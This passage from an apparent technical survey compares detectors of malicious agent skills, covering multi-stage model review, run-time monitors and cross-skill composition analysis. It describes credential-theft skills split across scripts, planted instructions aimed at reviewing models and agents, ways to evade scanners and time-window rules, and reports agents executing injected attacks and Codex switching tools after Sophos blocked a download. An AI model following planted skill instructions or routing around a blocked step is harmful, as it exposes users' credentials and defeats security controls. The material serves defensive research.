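*SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested single prompts with small models. Gemma 4 E4B, which runs on one graphics card, flagged only 6 of the 157 malicious skills that Liu, Chen and colleagues had confirmed, along with 6 of 299 harmless ones. In *SkillVetBench* (2026), a single prompt missed 26% of 78 malicious skills, or 22% when it included worked examples. The structured judge built by SkillVetBench's developers missed none, but they tested it on only 100 skills from their own benchmark. Neither test varied the distance between the credential read and the network request, so distance may explain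 only some of the misses.

### Requested files and fixed sequences

In one kind of multi-turn review, the model chooses which files to read and requests them from the program. Datadog's BewAIre works this way, though it reviews code changes and software packages rather than skills. Doutre, Peronnet and colleagues explain in *From single pull requests to full software packages* that a cheap model screens the code first. If it finds anything suspicious, a stronger model receives a map of the package showing file paths, sizes and function locations, along with a tool that returns any lines it requests. Given `storm-report`, such a model could read the credential script, see that it prints its result, and then look for whatever uses that output.

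On malicious packages, this approach reached 95.2% end-to-end accuracy, compared with 94.1% when the stronger model received the whole package. The measure also penalises failed runs, which were common with large packages, so the gain may not come from better judgement. Datadog estimates that a median-sized package costs 2.5 cents and one at the 90th percentile costs 7.2 cents, assuming 95% of packages stop at the first model.

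SkillSieve, SkillLite and Cisco's scanner use a fixed sequence of separate model calls. A program sets in advance which calls to make and what to include in each prompt. The calls share no memory, so a later call has access to an earlier finding only if the program passes it on. SkillProbe, a research system that divides the review among several agents, also has fixed phases, but its agents can load tools as they work. A fixed sequence makes costs easier to predict, but the model can't retrieve a file that the program left out.

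### Four turns on `storm-report`

Here is a simple fixed sequence for the version of `storm-report` that splits the theft between two scripts:

| Turn | Question | Findings to pass on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Which secrets does the skill read? | `collect.js`, line 12, reads `~/.aws/credentials` and prints the contents |
| 2 | Where does it send data? | `forecast.js` contacts the weather service; `send.js`, line 30, posts its argument to an unknown host; SKILL.md tells the agent to pass it the output of `collect.js` |
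| 3 | Does the stated purpose explain both? | A forecast doesn't need cloud credentials, and the description never mentions the unknown host |
| 4 | What is the verdict? | Malicious, citing both lines and the instruction that connects them |

If the model notes only "reads a configuration file" in turn 1, it has no reason to object in turn 3, since many weather skills have a configuration file. In turn 2, it has to record what `send.js` transmits as well as the host, because the same request could carry harmless usage statistics.

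Suppose the model misses the read in turn 1 because `collect.js` builds the file path from pieces. It still finds the unknown host in turn 2, but in turn 3 it sees an undocumented request with no secret attached. It might conclude that the skill is badly documented, and could then clear it in turn 4. If each of the first three turns independently preserves the necessary facts 95% of the time, the last turn has all the evidence about 86% of the time. Including the original files in later turns lets the model recover from an omission, but makes the prompt long again.

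Datadog ran into this problem with BewAIre. BewAIre's first model classified domains that resembled Datadog's own as legitimate. A benign verdict at that stage ends the review, so the code never reached the stronger model. The developers added a fixed check that runs before the first model and compares every domain in the code with a list of likely imitations.

### SkillSieve's filter, questions and jury

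Hou and Yang (2026), in *SkillSieve*, use model calls only for skills that look suspicious to a cheap filter. Their system has three layers:

1. **Filter.** About 60 text patterns, a code parser and checks of the skill's metadata and instructions produce a risk score from 0 to 1. A skill that scores below 0.3 passes as safe.
2. **Four questions.** The model Kimi 2.5 answers four questions about each remaining skill, in parallel. Do the instructions match the stated purpose? Does the purpose justify the permissions? Do the instructions hide anything? Do the scripts match SKILL.md?
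3. **Jury.** Three models from different companies (GLM-5.1, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.1) judge the skill separately. If they disagree, they review each other's evidence and vote again.

The four questions receive the filter's findings but not each other's answers. Each prompt also contains the full skill, so SkillSieve narrows the model's task without shortening what it has to read. The program then combines the four risk scores, each from 0 to 1, in the order of the questions above:

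*R* = 0.35*a* + 0.25*b* + 0.25*c* + 0.15*d*.

A skill goes to the jury if *R* is at least 0.4. No single answer can raise *R* that far, because the largest weight is 0.35. Suppose the stated purpose of `storm-report` is to save forecasts to the user's cloud storage, and the model accepts this explanation. With scores of 0.2, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.9, *R* is 0.33, and the skill passes despite a strong warning that its scripts don't match its instructions.

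Hou and Yang tested each stage on 390 labelled skills, 55 of them malicious:

| Layers used | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | 34.2% | 100% | 31.6% |
| Filter and four questions | 66.3% | 100% | 8.4% |
| All three | 91.2% | 94.5% | 1.5% |

The questions removed 78 false alarms without losing a malicious skill. The jury removed 23 of the remaining 28 but also cleared three malicious skills. SkillSieve lets the jury clear a skill only by unanimous vote, so its three different models must all have made the same mistake on each of those skills.

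If two jurors still rate a skill safe after the second vote and one doesn't, SkillSieve treats it as malicious and sends it to a person. This happened with four skills. A majority vote would have cleared the three harmless ones but missed the malicious one, `grok-scraper`.

The filter's perfect recall is less impressive than it looks, because Hou and Yang chose the 0.3 threshold after seeing that the lowest-scoring malicious skill in the benchmark had 0.35. Many of the benchmark's skills also share authors. When they tested a separate machine-learning classifier on skills by authors it had not seen, its F1 score fell from 0.918 to 0.671.

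About a third of the false alarms that remained after the four questions came from cryptocurrency and wallet skills. These skills use private keys and contact exchanges for legitimate reasons, much as `sun-report` uses its API key. Hou and Yang suggest telling the model what is normal in each field and sending a skill to the jury only if at least one question produces a strong warning.

SkillSieve also detected all 100 credential-theft skills generated to test it with five evasion techniques, including 20 that split the theft across files. None of the techniques involved text addressed to the reviewing model. Such text could be effective, because every prompt includes the full skill. For example, a line in SKILL.md claiming that a security team had approved the upload would appear in the prompts for all four questions and all three jurors. The filter looks for wording typical of prompt injection,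 but this can also flag harmless skills. It flagged `lark-mail` because its documentation quotes "Ignore previous instructions" as an example of what to block, though the reviewing model's answers to the four questions cleared it.

On a $440 computer, the filter scanned 49,592 ClawHub skills in 31 minutes and sent 14% of them to the models. Each of those costs about 4 cents to review, so the average across all skills is 0.6 cents, or $297 for the registry. Hou and Yang estimate that it would cost $496 for a single model to read every skill. In the benchmark, the filter sent 41% of skills to the models, so the savings depend heavily on the mix of skills.

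The verdicts can also change between runs, even at temperature 0, a setting meant to make a model's output as repeatable as possible. Hou and Yang therefore describe their results as a snapshot of one run.

### SkillLite's evidence for a small model

SkillLite is for people who want to review skills on their own machines, because the code is private or they can't run a large model. A small model is bad at finding evidence in a large skill, so Ou and colleagues leave most of the search to ordinary programs:

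1. Fixed analysers search every file for sensitive operations, hidden payloads and attempts to control the agent.
2. The model reads SKILL.md and lists the skill's purpose and the capabilities it should need.
3. A program attaches the source file and surrounding code to each finding and compiles a report.
4. The model receives the report, SKILL.md and its earlier description of the purpose. It considers whether each behaviour is necessary, looks for innocent explanations and decides whether the findings form an "abuse chain".

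For `storm-report`, the chain would be the credential read and the post to the unknown host. This amounts to a co-occurrence check followed by a coherence check. Text in the skill can't make the fixed analysers omit the credential read, but it could still mislead the model in steps 2 and 4, which both rely on the attacker's SKILL.md.

Ou and colleagues compared SkillLite with a single prompt on three data sets, using Gemma 4 E4B. The third data set contains the 157 skills from Liu, Chen and colleagues.

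| Data set | Malicious / harmless skills | One prompt: precision / recall | SkillLite: precision / recall | Seconds per skill, one prompt / SkillLite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalSkillBench | 3,944 / 4,000 | 99.2% / 47.4% | 94.4% / 86.9% | 10.2 / 27.4 |
| SkillTrustBench | 2,863 / 1,643 | 87.3% / 64.0% | 97.1% / 96.1% | 11.8 / 28.5 |
| Confirmed real attacks | 157 / 299 | 50.0% / 3.8% | 89.2% / 73.7% | 9.2 / 19.4 |

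The models ran locally, and Ou and colleagues report running time rather than monetary cost. SkillLite's recall rises most on the real attacks, from 6 detected skills to about 116. But on that data set it performs worse on packages with more than five files, where a credential read and a network request are most likely to be far apart. It also does poorly on real skills without code, a group that would include a `storm-report` made only of instructions.

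The researchers then removed one part of the system at a time and repeated the SkillTrustBench test, which gives an idea of what happens when a turn receives incomplete information:

| Version | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Full SkillLite | 97.1% | 96.1% |
| Without the analysers' findings | 94.4% | 32.6% |
| Without the description of the purpose | 99.6% | 29.2% |
| Without the surrounding code | 94.5% | 61.2% |

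All three incomplete versions have lower recall than a single prompt containing the whole skill, which reached 64.0%, so a chain of calls can do worse than a single call if a component is missing. This may be partly because, under the final prompt, a sensitive capability alone doesn't count as evidence of malice, so the model is likely to answer "harmless" when the rest of the evidence is missing. However, the test removes a component from every review, so it exaggerates how much an occasional missed finding would reduce overall recall.

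The choice of model still matters. With Mixtral, an older open model, SkillLite's recall on SkillTrustBench was only 30.1%, up from 1.4% with a single prompt.

### Cisco's second pass

Cisco's Skill Scanner uses a later model call mainly to remove false alarms. According to Cisco's *Architecture*, the scanner runs its fixed analysers first. If the user has enabled the language-model analyser, that analyser then reviews the skill, using a list of the skill's files and the most serious findings so far. An optional "meta-analyzer" runs last, which Cisco's *FAQ* describes as a second model pass that reviews all the findings and filters out likely false positives.

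Ideally, the second pass would dismiss the fixed analysers' findings on `sun-report`, but keep and connect those on `storm-report`. Cisco says the meta-analyzer in its code-editor extension looks for attack chains across findings. In Skill Scanner, the program adds notes on co-occurring findings only after the models have finished, so the models have to connect the pair without those notes.

The scanner can also run the language-model analyser several times and keep only the findings that most runs agree on, which Cisco calls consensus mode. If each run reports a finding with probability *p*, independently, the chance that at least two of three runs report it is

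3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³.

A majority vote over three runs keeps a false finding that appears in 20% of runs only 10% of the time, and keeps a true one that appears in 90% of runs 97% of the time. But if the model detects a subtle theft in only 40% of runs, the vote keeps that finding just 35% of the time. Voting therefore makes verdicts steadier but also discards findings that the model usually misses. Keeping any finding from any of the three runs would catch that theft 78% of the time, but it would also produce more false alarms. Either way, three runs cost about three times as much as one.

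Ou and colleagues tested Cisco's scanner with and without Gemma 4 E4B. On the 157 confirmed malicious skills and 299 harmless ones, adding the model raised recall from 7.2% to 81.5% and precision from 45.8% to 61.8%. It also raised the false positive rate from 4.4% to 26.4% and the time per skill from 0.1 to 20.1 seconds. On MalSkillBench, the false positive rate rose from 12.0% to 46.0%. The researchers don't mention enabling the meta-analyzer, so these may be the kind of false alarms it would remove.

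Cisco says on its *Skill Scanner* page that the meta-analyzer significantly reduces noise without weakening detection, but gives no figures. The closest independent evidence concerns NVIDIA's SkillSpector, which also has a model re-review earlier findings. In *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026), this step lowered SkillSpector's false positive rate from 17.3% to 7.0% with Qwen3.6 as the reviewing model and to 10.3% with DeepSeek-V4. In the same comparison, Cisco's scanner reached an F1 score of 0.919 with its best model. In Ou and colleagues' tests, which used different skills, its highest F1 score with Gemma was 0.864.

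### SkillProbe's division of roles

*SkillProbe* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides a review among different agents. A Gatekeeper looks for malicious patterns and risky dependencies. In a second phase, one agent lists the capabilities declared in the documentation, another lists those in the code, and a third compares the two lists. This separation is useful for `storm-report` because the agent listing what the code does does not have to start from the attacker's description.

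The third phase, the Flow Simulator, looks for dangerous combinations of skills, such as one that outputs credentials and another that sends data to the network. It gives each skill risk labels, then checks whether the labels that occur together in a set of skills match any of nine rules.

Guo and colleagues draw a network of 499 risky skills with 32,328 links for data exfiltration, and conclude that risk spreads through the whole group. But they link any two skills with the same type of risk, whether or not one would pass data to the other. About 255 skills with the same label would produce that many links, so the network is weak evidence of actual thefts.

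Their test of eight models shows how much a verdict can depend on which model does the review. On the same 20 popular skills, GPT-5.2-Codex marked 5% as needing attention and Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked 45%. Average review time ranged from 18.5 seconds per skill with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to 282 seconds with Nex-N1.1. The skills had no independent labels, so the test can't measure precision or recall, and the strictest model wasn't necessarily the most accurate. Guo and colleagues also warn that a system of auditing agents can become a target, since the agents must read untrusted material.

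### SkillScan and the true alarms a model dismisses

*Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared its own detector, SkillScan, with three conventional code scanners on 100 skills, half of them vulnerable. SkillScan selects candidates with fixed patterns and a set of text classifiers, and then Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, reviews them.

| Detector | Precision | Recall |
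|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 91.2% | 58.0% |
| Semgrep | 87.4% | 64.0% |
| Snyk Code | 84.8% | 68.0% |
| SkillScan | 86.0% | 82.0% |

These figures are for vulnerable skills, not malicious ones. A skill counts as vulnerable if, for example, it installs packages without fixing their versions, which honest developers often do. The comparison is also doubtful, because none of the four precision figures corresponds to a whole number of skills, and the researchers write elsewhere in the same paper that they did not benchmark SkillScan against these tools.

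SkillScan's higher recall probably comes from patterns written for skills, including their instructions, rather than from the model. In a separate test on 200 skills, the fixed patterns alone had 71.4% precision and 91.2% recall. Adding the later stages raised precision to 86.7% but lowered recall to 82.5%, which suggests that the model mostly removes false alarms, along with some true ones.

The same thing happened in *SkillGate*, on malicious files. Adding a model after the pattern filter cut the false positive rate from 27.1% to 1.1%, but recall fell from 90.0% to 76.9%. The model removed 389 false alarms but also dismissed 20 correct alerts, or about 19 false alarms removed for each correct alert lost. SkillSieve's jury removed about eight. These ratios depend on how many malicious skills each test contains, so they don't show which model judged better.

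In SkillScan, the model can confirm a finding with a confidence of 0.6 but must reach 0.8 to overturn one from the fixed patterns. Liu and colleagues report that this difference reduced the number of vulnerable skills missed through the model's mistakes by 23%. However, the model estimates its own confidence, and its verdicts can change between runs. Over three runs on the same candidates, 94.5% of the verdicts were identical, and agreement fell to 91.0% when the researchers reworded the prompt. They recommend relying on fixed patterns where repeatable results matter and using the model for borderline cases.

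## AgentSpy and SkillDetonate: watching the read and the call at run time

A detector can also run a skill and record what happens. It installs the skill in an isolated environment containing fake credentials, gives an agent an ordinary task that calls for the skill, and logs the files that programs open and the servers they contact. The log covers the whole agent session, so if the agent reads a credential file in its third turn and contacts an unknown host in its fortieth, both events appear with timestamps.

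Such a log can include actions that no review of the skill's files would find. In the July campaign that Zenity Labs documented, the program that read the credentials arrived only at run time. However, the log covers only what the agent did in the recorded run.

### Two alerts from AgentSpy

*AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that starts a small virtual machine for each run and records system calls. These are the requests programs make to the operating system to open a file, start another program or connect to a server. An agent's own log lists only the commands the agent issued, so if the agent runs a script, the log shows the script but not the files it opens.

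AgentSpy's four classes of security rules cover credential reads, changes to files outside the agent's working folder, programs that run from untrusted locations or gain extra privileges, and connections to hosts outside an allowlist. Each rule tests one system call at a time.

The researchers' example is a malicious version of a citation-checking skill. It adds an instruction for the agent to run `sync_cache.sh` before reporting its results. The script uses `curl`, a common program for transferring data, to upload the user's private SSH keys to `drop.example.net`. It then runs the real citation check, so the user gets the expected result.

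| Log | What it contains |
|---|---|
| The agent's own log | `sync_cache.sh` ran and finished without an error |
| System calls | The script started, `curl` opened `/home/ubuntu/.ssh/id_rsa`, and `curl` connected to `drop.example.net` |

AgentSpy raises one alert for opening the private key and another for the connection. Neither alert shows that the key left the machine, and an unrelated read and connection could trigger the same two alerts.

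`storm-report` would raise both alerts too. `sun-report` would raise at most one, because a program can read an environment variable from its own memory without making a system call. Its connection to the weather service would trigger an alert only if that host were missing from the allowlist. The lack of a system call spares `sun-report` one alert, but it would also hide the read if a malicious skill stole a token from an environment variable.

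Bühler and colleagues tested the rules on five attacks from Skill-Inject, a benchmark of skills with planted instructions. The attacks were data theft, data destruction, denial of service, malware and a backdoor. An agent performed each task five times with the malicious instruction and five times without it:

| Type of run | Runs | Runs with an alert |
|---|---|---|
| The agent carried out the attack | 18 | 14 |
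| The agent received the instruction but did not carry out the attack | 7 | 0 |
| No malicious instruction | 25 | 0 |

All four misses were runs of the backdoor, which added an attacker's address to the Git settings but never contacted it. AgentSpy caught the data theft every time the agent carried it out, but the test covered only one theft script in at most five runs. The absence of false alarms in 32 runs is also weak evidence. Even if the runs were independent, that result would be compatible with a false alarm rate of up to about 9%, and these runs repeated the same five tasks.

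### Joining the alerts into a session rule

A session rule could combine AgentSpy's two alerts into a single, more serious one. The simplest version is a co-occurrence rule for the whole session. A stricter version also requires the call *c* to follow the read *r* within a time window *W*:

0 < *t(c)* − *t(r)* ≤ *W*.

Security-monitoring products already support rules like this. Sekoia documents a rule type that joins events if they share a field, such as a user name, and occur within a set time. The rule can also require the events to occur in a particular order. Google Cloud's *Match section syntax* describes grouping events by shared values within a time window.

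Grouping alerts by process would join the two `curl` alerts, but it would miss the two-script `storm-report`, where one process reads the credentials and another sends them. Grouping by session would catch both, but it would also join more unrelated alerts.

To see how the window and the order affect coincidences, imagine a harmless eight-hour session. The agent reads a secret halfway through, and unrelated programs contact unlisted hosts at six random times. The chance that the rule fires is:

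| Window | Either order | Read must come first |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 23% | 12% |
| 60 minutes | 82% | 55% |
| Whole session | 100% | 98% |

A short window removes most of these false alarms, but an attacker can evade a 10-minute window by waiting 11 minutes. Requiring the read to come before the network alert could also miss thefts, because AgentSpy's alert in the example marks when the connection opens. A program could connect, read the key and then send it over the open connection. An ordering rule would catch this only if the monitor also recorded when data was sent. The rule could then exclude transfers that finished before the read, since they can't have contained the secret.

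### SkillDetonate's markers

*Cloak and Detonate* presents SkillDetonate, which checks whether data from the read reaches the call. It runs an ordinary agent in a sandbox and never gives it a real secret. When a program opens a sensitive file, a virtual file system returns a unique marker, such as `#data7`, in place of the contents. With the two-script `storm-report`, this would work as follows:

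1. The first script opens the cloud credential file and receives `#data7`. SkillDetonate records which file the marker stands for.
2. The script prints `#data7`, and the host program adds this output to the model's context.
3. The model follows SKILL.md and writes a command that passes `#data7` to the second script.
4. SkillDetonate recognises the marker in the command and treats the script's input as sensitive.
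5. The second script posts its input to the unknown host. The host isn't on the allowlist, so SkillDetonate reports a leak.

Conventional tracing loses the data between steps 2 and 3, inside the language model. SkillDetonate doesn't have to trace the data through the model, because the marker exists only in the credential file. If the marker appears in the model's output, it must have come from that file. The marker is also a meaningless label with no synonyms, so the model is less likely to reword it. A skill might still evade the check by telling the model to spell the text backwards.

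Outside the model's context, SkillDetonate follows data through files and processes. If a process reads marked data, SkillDetonate marks every file the process writes afterwards, so encoding or encrypting the secret doesn't hide it. This rule can produce false paths. For example, if a backup tool reads its storage key and then writes an ordinary activity log, SkillDetonate marks the log too.

If `sun-report` kept its API key in a `.env` file, SkillDetonate would report a leak unless the weather service was on the allowlist.

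### How well the markers work

The researchers tested SkillDetonate on SkillJect, another benchmark of skills with planted instructions. They used 150 malicious and 50 harmless skills, each in three forms: the original, a version rewritten to avoid text rules, and a packed version that reveals its instructions only when it runs. SkillDetonate detected 96.7% of the malicious versions and wrongly flagged three of the 150 harmless ones (2%). Adding a fourth form, made with a separate evasion method, lowered average detection to 94.8%.

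SkillDetonate detected an average of 87.3% of 622 real malicious skills from MalSkillBench across the same three forms. The researchers excluded another 81 skills because they couldn't reproduce the attacks in a single Linux sandbox. Counting those as misses would lower detection of the unmodified skills from 87.6% to about 78%. These rates cover more than credential theft, since SkillDetonate also flags skills that write outside permitted folders or run programs from untrusted sources.

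The researchers then removed each of the tool's two main components in turn and repeated the SkillJect test:

| Version | Detected | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full SkillDetonate | 96.7% | 2.0% |
| Without data tracking | 95.8% | 16.0% |
| Without running instructions that appear during the session | 74.7% | 0.7% |

The version without data tracking judged skills by their final action alone, such as a call to an unlisted host. A session rule that required both a read and a call would flag fewer skills than this version but at least as many as the full one, so its false positive rate on the same runs would probably fall between their rates of 16% and 2%. The difference between those two rates is good evidence that tracing the data removes false alarms, although it comes from only 50 different harmless skills.

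The markers' extra precision takes time. SkillDetonate needed about 153 seconds per skill, compared with 21 seconds for Cisco's scanner in the same test.

### When the agent refuses to run the attack

Most of the real malicious skills that SkillDetonate missed did nothing harmful during the test, because the agent read the malicious instruction but didn't follow it. Others needed a server that no longer existed or an account the sandbox lacked, and a few timed out.

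*Runtime Skill Audit* (Lan and Xiao, 2026) shows why a run without suspicious behavior isn't enough to consider a skill safe. The system first examines a skill for risky features. It then writes a plausible user request, prepares the files and fake credentials that an attack would need, and has an agent carry out the request. Finally, it uses a language model to evaluate the resulting log.

One of their malicious skills, `report-brief-sync`, is presented as a tool for tidying report notes. Its helper script searches the notes for words such as "continuity" or "archive". If it finds one, it assembles the path of the agent's own login file and the address of a remote server from fragments, and prepares to post the file's contents to that server.

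During the test, the agent read the script, recognised the danger and refused to run it. The log therefore contained no network request, and a rule that requires both a credential read and a network call would not have flagged the skill. Lan and Xiao's system still labelled the skill malicious, with the verdict "harmful blocked", because the log included the code that the agent had inspected. A user whose model ran the script could have had their credentials stolen.

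The same problem affects how to interpret AgentSpy's results. It caught 14 of the 18 attacks that took place, but an auditor wants to know whether the skill is malicious, and AgentSpy raised an alert in only 14 of the 25 runs (56%) with a malicious instruction.

Repeating the test helps if the agent's refusals are random. If an agent carries out an attack in 72% of runs, as it did on average in the AgentSpy test, three independent runs would all pass without an attack only about 2% of the time. More runs won't reveal an attack that depends on a condition the tests never create, such as a particular date or a word in the user's notes.

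Lan and Xiao tested their system on 50 malicious and 50 harmless skills. It detected 44 of the malicious ones (88%) and wrongly flagged four of the harmless ones (8%). Only 12 of the malicious skills were in the category for network or credential exfiltration. The researchers also had an attacker repeatedly rewrite 20 malicious skills to evade static scanners. Two static scanners soon detected none, while the run-time audit still caught 19 or 20 in every round. Lan and Xiao caution that their tasks can't cover every trigger, so a skill that passes may still be malicious.

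### A read in one skill and a call in another

The read and the call can also come from different skills. *Scan Before You Install* (Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two legitimate skills. A backup skill copies SSH keys and cloud credentials into an archive in a shared folder. A debugging skill, by another author, uploads recent files from that folder to a public clipboard service, on the assumption that they are only diagnostic files. An attacker who controls a web page the agent reads could plant instructions there to run the backup skill and then the debugging skill, which would publish the credentials.

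A monitor covering the whole session would record both actions. Finding such pairs before the user runs them is harder, because the number of combinations grows quickly. If a user has 10 skills that read secrets and 20 others that use the network, a rule that pairs them freely produces

10 × 20 = 200 pairs.

Installing one more network skill adds another 10 pairs. Running each of the 200 pairs in isolation, at SkillDetonate's 153 seconds per test, would take eight and a half hours.

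In *Beyond Maliciousness*, Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) examined 6,309 skills, mostly of middling popularity, and found signs of credential access in 13% and network use in 31%. At those rates, a collection of 100 skills would include 13 that show signs of credential access and 31 that show signs of network use, which could form up to 403 pairs with one skill of each kind.

*When Safe Skills Collide* measured the effect on 651 ClawHub skills, none of which contained a forbidden combination by itself. A text-based scanner flagged 22.25% of the 211,575 possible pairs for at least one of ten forbidden combinations. It flagged 13,568 pairs for combining credential access with outbound network use. Two language models and a person checked 20 of these, and the person judged five to be real risks. Across all ten combinations, weighted by how common each one is, the share judged to be real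 risks was 18.2%.

An agent may not carry out the theft even when the risk is real. When the same researchers described pairs of abilities to three Claude models, the models attempted credential theft in only one of 27 runs.

### Capability-flow graphs

A detector can reduce the number of pairs by linking two skills only if an agent could plausibly pass data between them. Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis*, do this with a tool called KnotScryer. It connects an output of one skill to an input of another only if four conditions hold:

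- **Compatible types:** the second skill can use the kind of data the first one produces.
- **Visible output:** the agent can see the data. A log that the first skill keeps to itself doesn't count.
- **Controllable input:** the agent can supply the input. This rules out a skill that needs a login token the agent doesn't have.
- **Evidence:** the files of both skills support these conclusions.

KnotScryer then searches the graph for dangerous paths, such as one from private data to a network request that the user hasn't authorised. A language model checks whether a single plausible task could involve the whole path.

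Among 13,598 skills that ClawHub had labelled clean, KnotScryer found 612 dangerous chains. They include routes for prompt injection, unauthorised code execution and false information as well as data theft. The researchers planted malicious content where the first skill in each chain would read it, then tried the attack with nine combinations of agent program and model. On average, the attack worked on 79.2% of the chains.

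The graph greatly reduces the number of candidates. On 1,062 popular skills, SkillProbe-style matching of risk labels produced 829,462 associations, while KnotScryer produced 13 chains. Each of the 13 worked with at least one agent program. The researchers also tested a random sample of 500 label matches, and 16.5% of those attempts succeeded.

That 16.5% suggests KnotScryer misses a great deal. If the sample is representative, well over 100,000 of the label matches would also work, yet KnotScryer reported only 13 chains. This may be partly because it limits how many links and chains it keeps. The attack test may also be too easy to pass, since the planted text can name the skill the attacker wants the agent to use next. Li, Fu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't measure recall.

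KnotScryer also ignores data that passes through shared files, so it would miss the backup and debugging skills. Gandhi and colleagues' scanner can link skills through shared files, environment variables and the agent's context. It reports a path from a skill that reads sensitive data to one that sends data out. On 1,325 labelled sets of skills, about half of them risky, it had 98.7% precision and 99.6% recall across several kinds of dangerous interaction.

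Those sets came mostly from a benchmark built to contain such interactions. On 1,587 real skills from popular GitHub repositories, the scanner found only two dangerous combinations. In one, a feed monitor could bring in text that makes a login-diagnostic skill reveal an access token. The other paired a skill that searches old conversations with one that posts to Slack. When the researchers hid malicious instructions in a stored conversation, GPT-5.2-Codex followed them in two of 12 runs and GLM-5 in seven of 12.

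### Alerts from ordinary coding agents

Agents that handle credentials during normal work can also trigger run-time rules. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* covers seven days of data from customers' Windows machines in June 2026. Credential-access rules accounted for 56.2% of the blocking-rule hits linked to AI agents, measured by the number of machines affected. Sophos doesn't report how many agents triggered no rule or establish whether every hit was harmless, so this figure isn't a false positive rate.

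The most common credential rule detects programs that decrypt login data saved by a browser. In one case, the rule fired when Claude Code used `/browse`, a browser-automation skill from a popular pack called GStack, which decrypted browser data through PowerShell, a Windows command tool. Sophos considers this almost certainly harmless but says the rule was right to fire. A session rule that looks for a credential read followed by a call to an untrusted server could easily flag the same activity, since a browser skill may go on to visit many sites outside an allowlist.

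Agents also make network requests that look suspicious. OpenAI's Codex tried to download Python from its official site with a Windows tool that attackers often misuse. When Sophos blocked the download, Codex switched to another such tool. Unlike a rule based on the download method, an allowlist containing the official site would identify the destination as legitimate.

Sophos doesn't report how many machines had both a credential alert and a suspicious network request, so its data can't show how often a session rule would fire. Sophos describes the analysis as a first pass over a short period. It expects to adjust some rules for known agent behaviour but keep others unchanged, because actions such as decrypting browser credentials are risky whether a person or an agent starts them.

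## Missed attacks and false alarms in tests on real skills

The Sophos alert about a browser skill was technically correct, but the skill was almost certainly not stealing anything. ramimac.me's *Claude Code Skills Scanner Benchmark* calls such an alert a "benign true positive", meaning that the scanner correctly detects a pattern that has a legitimate purpose. A flag on `sun-report` would be another example. Outside researchers who test scanners disagree about whether to count such flags as errors, so their error rates measure different things.

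### Attacks that scanners miss

*AgentTrap* (Zhuang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) contains 91 malicious and 50 harmless tasks, each with an installed skill. Ten of the malicious tasks use popular ClawHub skills. For the other 81, the researchers added attacks to popular harmless skills, covering 16 kinds of harm. The harmless tasks come from the same pool and need similar powers, such as controlling a browser. A flag is correct if the skill contains any of the attacks, even one that doesn't involve a credential.

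| Scanner | Malicious flagged, of 91 | Harmless flagged, of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 0 | 0 |
| Cisco, fixed rules | 26 | 5 |
| MalBench, fixed rules | 31 | 7 |
| MalBench with a model | 44 | 3 |
| SkillScan with a model | 50 | 4 |
| The researchers' own model review | 80 | 2 |

SkillScan was the best scanner apart from the researchers' own, and it missed 41 attacks (45%). The researchers' scanner, which used GPT-5.4-mini with a prompt based partly on experts' analysis of plausible attacks, missed 11. The researchers also designed most of the attacks, so the prompt may suit this test unusually well. VirusTotal detected none of the attacks, but most of them were new, so this result is weaker evidence against it than it seems.

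If a scanner misses an attack, the agent may still refuse to carry it out, but this defence is unreliable. In Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 (now an older model) blocked 56 of the 91 attacks and carried out 33.

*Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé, 2026) searched 134,934 skills from three marketplaces. Its detector, Locate-and-Judge, runs each skill through a very small language model and measures the model's attention to each passage, a number that reflects how strongly the passage influences the model's processing. The researchers reasoned that a planted instruction has to attract attention to work. A stronger model then judges only the five highest-scoring passages. For comparison, the researchers also gave the stronger model the full text of every skill.

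Two reviewers examined 359 flagged skills and counted a skill as malicious if it would harm the user, the user's machine or the agent's intended operation. They confirmed 131, of which 49 were openly malicious and 82 hid the attack inside an apparently ordinary tool.

| Type of threat | Skills | Recall, five passages | Recall, full text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly malicious | 49 | 84% | 90% |
| Hidden, all types | 82 | 83% | 45% |
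| Hidden credential theft | 35 | 89% | 37% |
| All confirmed | 131 | 83% | 62% |

The difference is largest for hidden credential theft. The researchers attribute this to the long stretches of legitimate documentation around the malicious part. Locate-and-Judge missed 22 malicious skills, 13 of which contained an encoded download command that the program hadn't separated from the surrounding text.

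These recall figures are probably too high. All 131 skills were flagged by at least one of the two methods being compared, so an attack that both missed doesn't count against either. A better check is to count how many of the skills found by one method were also found by the other. The full-text review found 37 hidden malicious skills, and Locate-and-Judge flagged 23 of them, which is 62% rather than 83%. In a laboratory test with planted attacks, where the researchers knew every malicious skill, Locate-and-Judge caught only 11 of 21. The researchers also left out 121 of the 359 flagged skills because the reviewers couldn't agree on them.

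A rule that requires a sensitive read would miss one of the hidden thefts, because the skill opens no local files. It offers stock analysis but routes every request through a proxy server that the attacker controls, so the attacker can see the user's queries and any session tokens.

Registries that scan their skills miss attacks too. Wang and colleagues, who developed MalSkills, found 262 previously undisclosed malicious skills on ClawHub, skills.sh and Skills Directory, although all three registries had security checks. According to *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, two other registries, skillsmp.com and skills.rest, have no scanner.

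### Different results from the same scanner

A scanner's error rates depend heavily on how the testers set it up. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MaliciousSkillBench*, combined public collections of skills and kept three collections aside for a final test. Their results for Cisco's scanner look nothing like those of Truong-Le and colleagues:

| Test of Cisco's scanner, without a model | Setting | Malicious flagged | Harmless flagged |
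|---|---|---|---|
| Truong-Le and colleagues | Any alert counts | 91% | 55% |
| Zhuang and colleagues | Fixed rules, whole package | 29% | 10% |
| Wang and colleagues | Only high or critical alerts count, main instruction file only | 2.5% | 1.1% |

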